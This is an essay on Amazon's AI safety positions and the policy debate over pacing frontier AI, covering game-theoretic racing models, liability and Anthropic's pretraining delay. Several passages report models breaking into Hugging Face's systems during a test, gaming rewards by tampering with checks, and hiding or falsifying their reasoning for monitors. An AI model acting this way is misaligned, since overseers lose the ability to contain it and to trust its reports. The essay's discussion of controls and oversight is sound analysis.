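Amazon wanted the government to play a larger role in chip sales. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that officials from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had privately told Senate staff that they supported the GAIN AI Act. The bill would have made chipmakers such as Nvidia offer scarce AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. Its supporters presented it as a national security measure, but it would also have helped AWS, one of the largest American buyers of those chips.

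Amazon's signature on the European code counts in its favour, especially since Meta refused to sign. But the AI Act would have bound Amazon anyway, and signing made it easier to show compliance. Jassy also reportedly took a safety concern to officials in June 2026, even though this would probably hurt Amazon's sales.

This record fits a company that will share information with officials and accept rules it cannot avoid, but has not used its influence to get binding safety rules passed. It also fits the September statement, in which Amazon promised to cooperate but did not ask for a law. It gives little support to the more generous reading that Amazon was inviting the government to decide when a model is safe enough.

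### The new Congress

The November 2026 elections made it harder for companies to leave that question open. Democrats won both houses by wide margins and will take control in January 2027. A month before the vote, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Amazon would be an obvious witness on the withdrawal of Fable 5, because the public still knows of Jassy's conversations only through unnamed sources.

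Strong federal legislation has become much more likely, according to the publication Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026). It would still need Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override his veto. On the day of the accord he promised never to "stifle" AI, but he also approved a text that mentions future "laws or regulations", which leaves him some room to accept legislation.

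One possible bargain would give companies a single national law in place of state laws, in return for mandatory testing and incident reporting. Amazon has already lobbied for a single national law, but it has not said whether it would accept the testing and reporting requirements.

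## Whether testing before release removes the choice between progress and safety

Amazon has not explained why it sees no choice between progress and safety. The argument behind its September statement probably runs like this:

1. People benefit from a better model once a company releases it.
2. A model can harm people only after its release.
3. Testing finds a model's dangers, and safeguards contain them without making the model much less useful.
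4. Every company tests and safeguards its models before releasing them.
5. So the public gets both progress and safety.

The conclusion follows if the four premises are true. Tests of Amazon's Nova models have shown how much a test can miss, and people could dispute the other premises even if tests were perfect.

Hardly anyone would deny that a company can improve its models and also make them safer. Amazon's claim is interesting only if it means that making models safer slows progress too little to worry about.

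### What safety costs and what it saves

While a company tests a finished model, nobody outside the company can use it. Safeguards still have drawbacks after the launch. Fable 5's classifier, for example, blocked harmless requests from programmers.

Amazon's best reply is that unsafe products hold back progress too. At the AWS conference in early December, Matt Garman said customers often tell him they don't trust AI agents enough to use them, according to *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026). His example was an agent that makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps. The chance that it completes 1,000 steps without a mistake is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37% (Garman said 35%), and few companies would let such an agent move money.

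If engineers cut the error rate to 0.01%, the chance of a perfect run rises to about 90%. A bank might then give the agent work that it previously had to withhold, so making the agent safer would also make it more useful. Garman's calculation is a little pessimistic, because an agent can sometimes notice and correct a mistake, but he is right that tiny error rates add up over long tasks.

AWS now sells a product for this problem called Greenlight, which uses automated reasoning, a form of mathematical logic, to check whether an agent's actions obey a set of rules. A retailer might forbid refunds above $200 without a manager's approval. Greenlight would give the same result every time, whereas a second AI model checking the first might occasionally let a $500 refund through. Most organisations currently have people check each step, as Mzekandaba noted, so a reliable automatic check would also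 save time, though it can enforce only the rules people have written.

AWS is counting on stronger safeguards and lower prices to win over businesses as Microsoft and Google catch up, according to AFP's *Amazon Banks on Trust to Drive Business Adoption of AI Agents* (2026). Amazon therefore has a financial interest in its claim that safety and progress go together.

Deoras, an AWS executive, made a similar case for testing to Fortune (2026). He recommended a sandbox, a closed environment where an agent can try things and fail without affecting real systems. Without one, he said, an agent will either "play conservative" or take actions that are too risky. An engineer with a good sandbox can let an agent attempt more.

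The mistakes in all of these examples hurt the customer, who will pay to avoid them, but safeguards against misuse mostly protect other people. A hospital gains little when a classifier stops a stranger from writing ransomware, and the same classifier can block legitimate work by the hospital's own security team. Reliability can even make misuse worse, because an agent that can complete 1,000 steps without a mistake is also useful to criminals.

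Even when testing is clearly worth the delay, each further month eventually prevents less harm. Suppose each month of delay costs the public $100 million in lost benefits, while the first month of testing prevents $400 million of harm, the second $150 million and the third $50 million. Testing saves more than it costs for the first two months but not in the third, and somebody has to decide whether to continue.

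The answer changes if the third month of testing also has a 1% chance of preventing a $50 billion disaster. That chance is worth $500 million on average, which easily justifies another month. Nobody can measure such odds well, so two honest companies could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model is ready.

### Harm before release

A model can harm people even before its release. For instance, thieves can copy its weights while the developer is still testing it. Amazon's framework, which details security practices, addresses this risk better than the company's September statement.

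A company's own use of a model can also cause harm. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, Mills (2026) confirmed that these models were unreleased. Mills wrote that unreleased models had caused some of the industry's other shocking safety incidents, but did not name them.

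Amazon's rule would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was testing its models' abilities before release, as the rule requires. Amazon's framework also requires testing the limits of a model's abilities. If the sandbox fails, this kind of test is more dangerous with a more capable model.

By November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI had told Mills that many employees no longer thought the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources described those models as far more powerful than the public ones, and difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. They were anonymous, and people worried enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical of their colleagues. But neither company denied the account in the responses Mills quoted.

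Some people at the companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. A company that did this could run an unsafe model and still follow Amazon's rule, because it would never release the model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said that the company's responsibility begins in training.

People can also benefit from a model that no one outside its developer can use. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Companies could keep their best models and sell only what they make with them, such as products for science and business. This would stop customers from misusing the models directly, but it would also leave a few companies with abilities that nobody else could examine or match.

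Mills gave two reasons why testing may get harder. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model earns rewards for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning them by cheating. For example, a model rewarded for writing programs that pass a set of checks might learn to tamper with the checks. Sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. A company could then follow Amazon's rule in good faith and still release a model that had only learned to look safe.

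A company can use a model for AI research while still testing it for release. Suppose it finishes a model in January and tests it carefully for six months. During that time, its engineers use the model to help build a more powerful one, which they finish in June. When the first model goes on sale in July, no outsider has tested the second. The longer the company tests before release, the further its internal models may get ahead of what the public knows about.

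Amazon's framework would allow this, since Amazon promises safeguards "before deploying" a dangerous model, not before its own engineers use it.

### Garman's case for engineering

Garman proposed a way to control AI that could work before release as well as after it. He explained it in a blog post on 23 November, which Bensinger (2026) described in *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI safety*. Garman wrote, "No one relies on the emergency brake as their main source of protection." He wanted engineers to design AI systems like cars, whose ordinary brakes, steering and suspension keep people safe on every drive.

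He argued that a company should seldom need the emergency brake, which he said was there "as a last resort".

Garman wanted companies to control what an AI system can do "regardless of what's running inside" it. An agent should have no more permissions than the person operating it, and often far fewer. For example, if an accounts clerk can approve payments of up to $5,000, the clerk's agent might only be allowed to prepare them. Garman also called for developers to stress-test these controls, because AI sometimes acts unexpectedly, and to monitor their models continuously.

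Limits on an agent's permissions have an important advantage over a rule about release, because a laboratory can apply them on the first day it uses a model, long before any customer sees it. The limits also don't depend on the model being honest, since an agent's intentions matter less if it has no password for a system.

But OpenAI had also built controls to isolate its models, and they failed. OpenAI probably needed better engineering, as Garman could reply, but that takes time, and the models companies must contain are improving quickly. A driver who isn't sure about the ordinary brakes should drive slowly until someone has checked them. Amodei is asking for something like this, and he opposes a complete stop, so Garman's objection to relying on the emergency brake is a weak argument against pacing.

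Garman's controls also don't bind a criminal who downloads a model such as Ergo, which Amazon published eight days after his post.

It is unclear what Garman thinks about halting development. According to Bensinger, Garman warned that "hype" about AI safety can distract leaders from building software that acts responsibly. Bensinger then wrote that "that might include halting production of new models", even though others release models without proper testing. Garman may have meant that hype could push a company into a pointless halt while its competitors carried on, or that responsible engineering sometimes requires a halt, whatever competitors do.

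The warning about a pointless halt fits the rest of the post better. If that is what he meant, he was describing a problem of competition that also affects Amazon's own rule.

### Why a careful company might rush

In a hypothetical case, two companies are about to release competing models, and each can test its model fully or rush it out. Points stand for profit and anything else the companies value. If both test, they get 3 points each. If one rushes while the other tests, the one that rushes gets 4 and the other gets 0, because customers have signed contracts with the first company by the time the tested model arrives. If both rush, neither gets ahead and both have accidents, so they get 1 each.

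The table shows A's points. B faces the same choice.

| A's choice | If B tests | If B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Test fully | 3 | 0 |
| Rush | 4 | 1 |
| Rush and pay a penalty of 2 | 2 | −1 |

Without a penalty, A does better by rushing, whatever B does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if B tests, and 1 instead of 0 if B rushes. The same is true for B, so both rush and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

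A 2-point penalty for rushing reverses the result. If B tests, A now gets 3 for testing and 2 for rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 for testing and −1 for rushing. Testing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both companies test and neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would work, because rushing never gains a company more than 1 point.

This is a good explanation of Amazon's warning about risks if the industry doesn't act "collectively". But agreeing on the goal isn't enough, because both companies in the game could sincerely say that every model should be ready and safe before release and still have a reason to rush. In September, Amazon asked for collective action without naming a penalty or anyone who could impose one.

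Real companies compete repeatedly, which makes it easier for them to keep testing. Suppose A and B each release a new model every year, and each tests as long as the other does. If one rushes, the other rushes every year from then on. Let *d* be how much a company values a point next year compared with a point now. Testing every year earns 3 points a year, which is worth 3 ÷ (1 − *d*) in total. Rushing earns 4 points now and 1 in each later year, which is worth 4 + *d* ÷ (1 − *d*). Testing is worth more whenever *d* is greater than one third. Most companies value next year more than that, so they might keep testing even without a penalty for rushing.

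The threat of retaliation only works if each company can see what the other is doing, which is hard before a release, and expects the competition to last. A company that believes AI will soon build better AI may expect this year's winner to stay ahead for good, so the threat of retaliation next year would have little effect on it.

Rewarding companies for testing can work as well as penalizing them for rushing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a safe practice is possible and market forces push others to copy it. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amazon is counting on something similar when it uses safeguards to attract business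 customers.

Amodei admitted that competition can also push standards down, and that leading gives Anthropic more influence but speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks they don't justify a faster race. The objection is strongest for the most capable models, because recruits can choose a company for its better safety practices but may be just as attracted to the one with the best model.

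### Does liability supply the penalty?

Zuckerberg's answer to the game, going by the remarks that Huamani reported, would be that liability already supplies the penalty.

A company will compare its gain from rushing with the penalty it expects, which is the damages multiplied by the chance of having to pay them. Suppose a rushed model causes harm, and a court would award damages worth 8 points. If victims can prove their case a quarter of the time, the expected penalty is 2 points, and both companies test. If they can prove it only a tenth of the time, the expected penalty is 0.8 points, and both rush.

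Nobody knows the chance, but there are reasons to think it is often low. When someone uses a model to help write malware, the victim may never find out which one. If the attacker used a downloaded copy, the developer may have no record of the conversation either.

Liability works worst for the largest harms. A company worth $50 billion can't pay for $300 billion of damage, so the threat of a bill larger than it can pay doesn't make it any more careful. Amodei's fear, that a swarm of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, describes this kind of case. Companies also pay almost nothing for near misses. The Hugging Face break-in did little economic damage, so any compensation would probably be small, however serious the warning was.

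Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed a safety law. He rejected the idea that liability alone could ensure safety. Mowshowitz agreed, writing that liability is vital but "the incentives do not line up".

The penalty could come from government instead. Amodei proposed that officials should be able to block a dangerous model's release, and also its training or internal use, which would cover the harms that Amazon's rule misses. The power would not apply to Chinese laboratories. Amodei thinks these are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones, so American companies could probably accept delays of weeks but not years.

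### What slowing down has achieved so far

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had already slowed down a little. It had delayed *pretraining*, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, according to the paragraph of the essay that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

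*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no security incident had prompted the delay to pretraining and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei also listed pausing model launches among Anthropic's voluntary practices. Amazon's rule requires pausing a launch when a model isn't ready. Delaying pretraining goes further, because Anthropic decided that its security and alignment weren't good enough for a model that didn't exist yet.

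The other new measure is a waiting period. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency make it much longer.

He does not want to ban AI from all AI research. Anthropic has used models for years to make its chips' calculations more efficient and to write code for filtering data. He thinks fully autonomous self-improvement, at the other extreme, would be dangerous and may soon be possible. A waiting period gives people time to study a new model before it starts speeding up work on the next one.

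The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much extra time these measures would provide. The table gives the median estimates from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026).

| Measure | What it postpones | By how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
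| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every model improvement from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic put off pretraining for about 42 days but delayed dangerous capabilities by perhaps 2 or 3 days, probably because its other research continued. Its researchers can keep finding better training methods during the six weeks and use them when training starts. Waiting periods delay dangerous capabilities more because they interrupt the process by which each model helps build the next, and the interruptions add up.

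These figures come from a model of the future, and Lifland stressed that the estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain. The AI Futures Project also wants a much stronger slowdown than Amodei does, which could incline it to judge his measures weak. But Lifland thought the 2-to-3-day figure was slightly too low and welcomed the waiting period, so there is little sign that he was trying to belittle Anthropic.

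Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because launching its next model six weeks late could lose Anthropic many customers to a competitor even if the delay hardly changes when AI becomes dangerous.

The delay may still have improved safety to some degree. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, that protection will long outlast the delay. The estimate of 2 to 3 days covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how well prepared Anthropic will be. Anthropic had not finished the work by early December, so nobody could yet judge the results.

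Anthropic also acted without waiting for its competitors, which a company in the simple game would never do. It may have expected the delay to do it little harm, or expected recruits, customers and lawmakers to reward it. It may also care more about safety than the game's points reflect. But Anthropic can end the experimental 14-day wait whenever it likes, and it will be most tempted to when a competitor is about to overtake it.

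Supporters of slowing down also disagree about what to limit. Amodei wants government to be able to block models whose safeguards are no longer adequate for their abilities. Amazon's rule uses a similar test, but only at release. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which officials can measure more easily than they can agree that a model is safe. He also supports letting government block models, but expects those decisions to be contentious because the science of assessing risk is still so poor.

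The larger disagreement is over how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks people can make the risks of AI "very small" with the right choices, and he opposes a pause. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but doesn't expect them to do the same for much more capable systems. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown.
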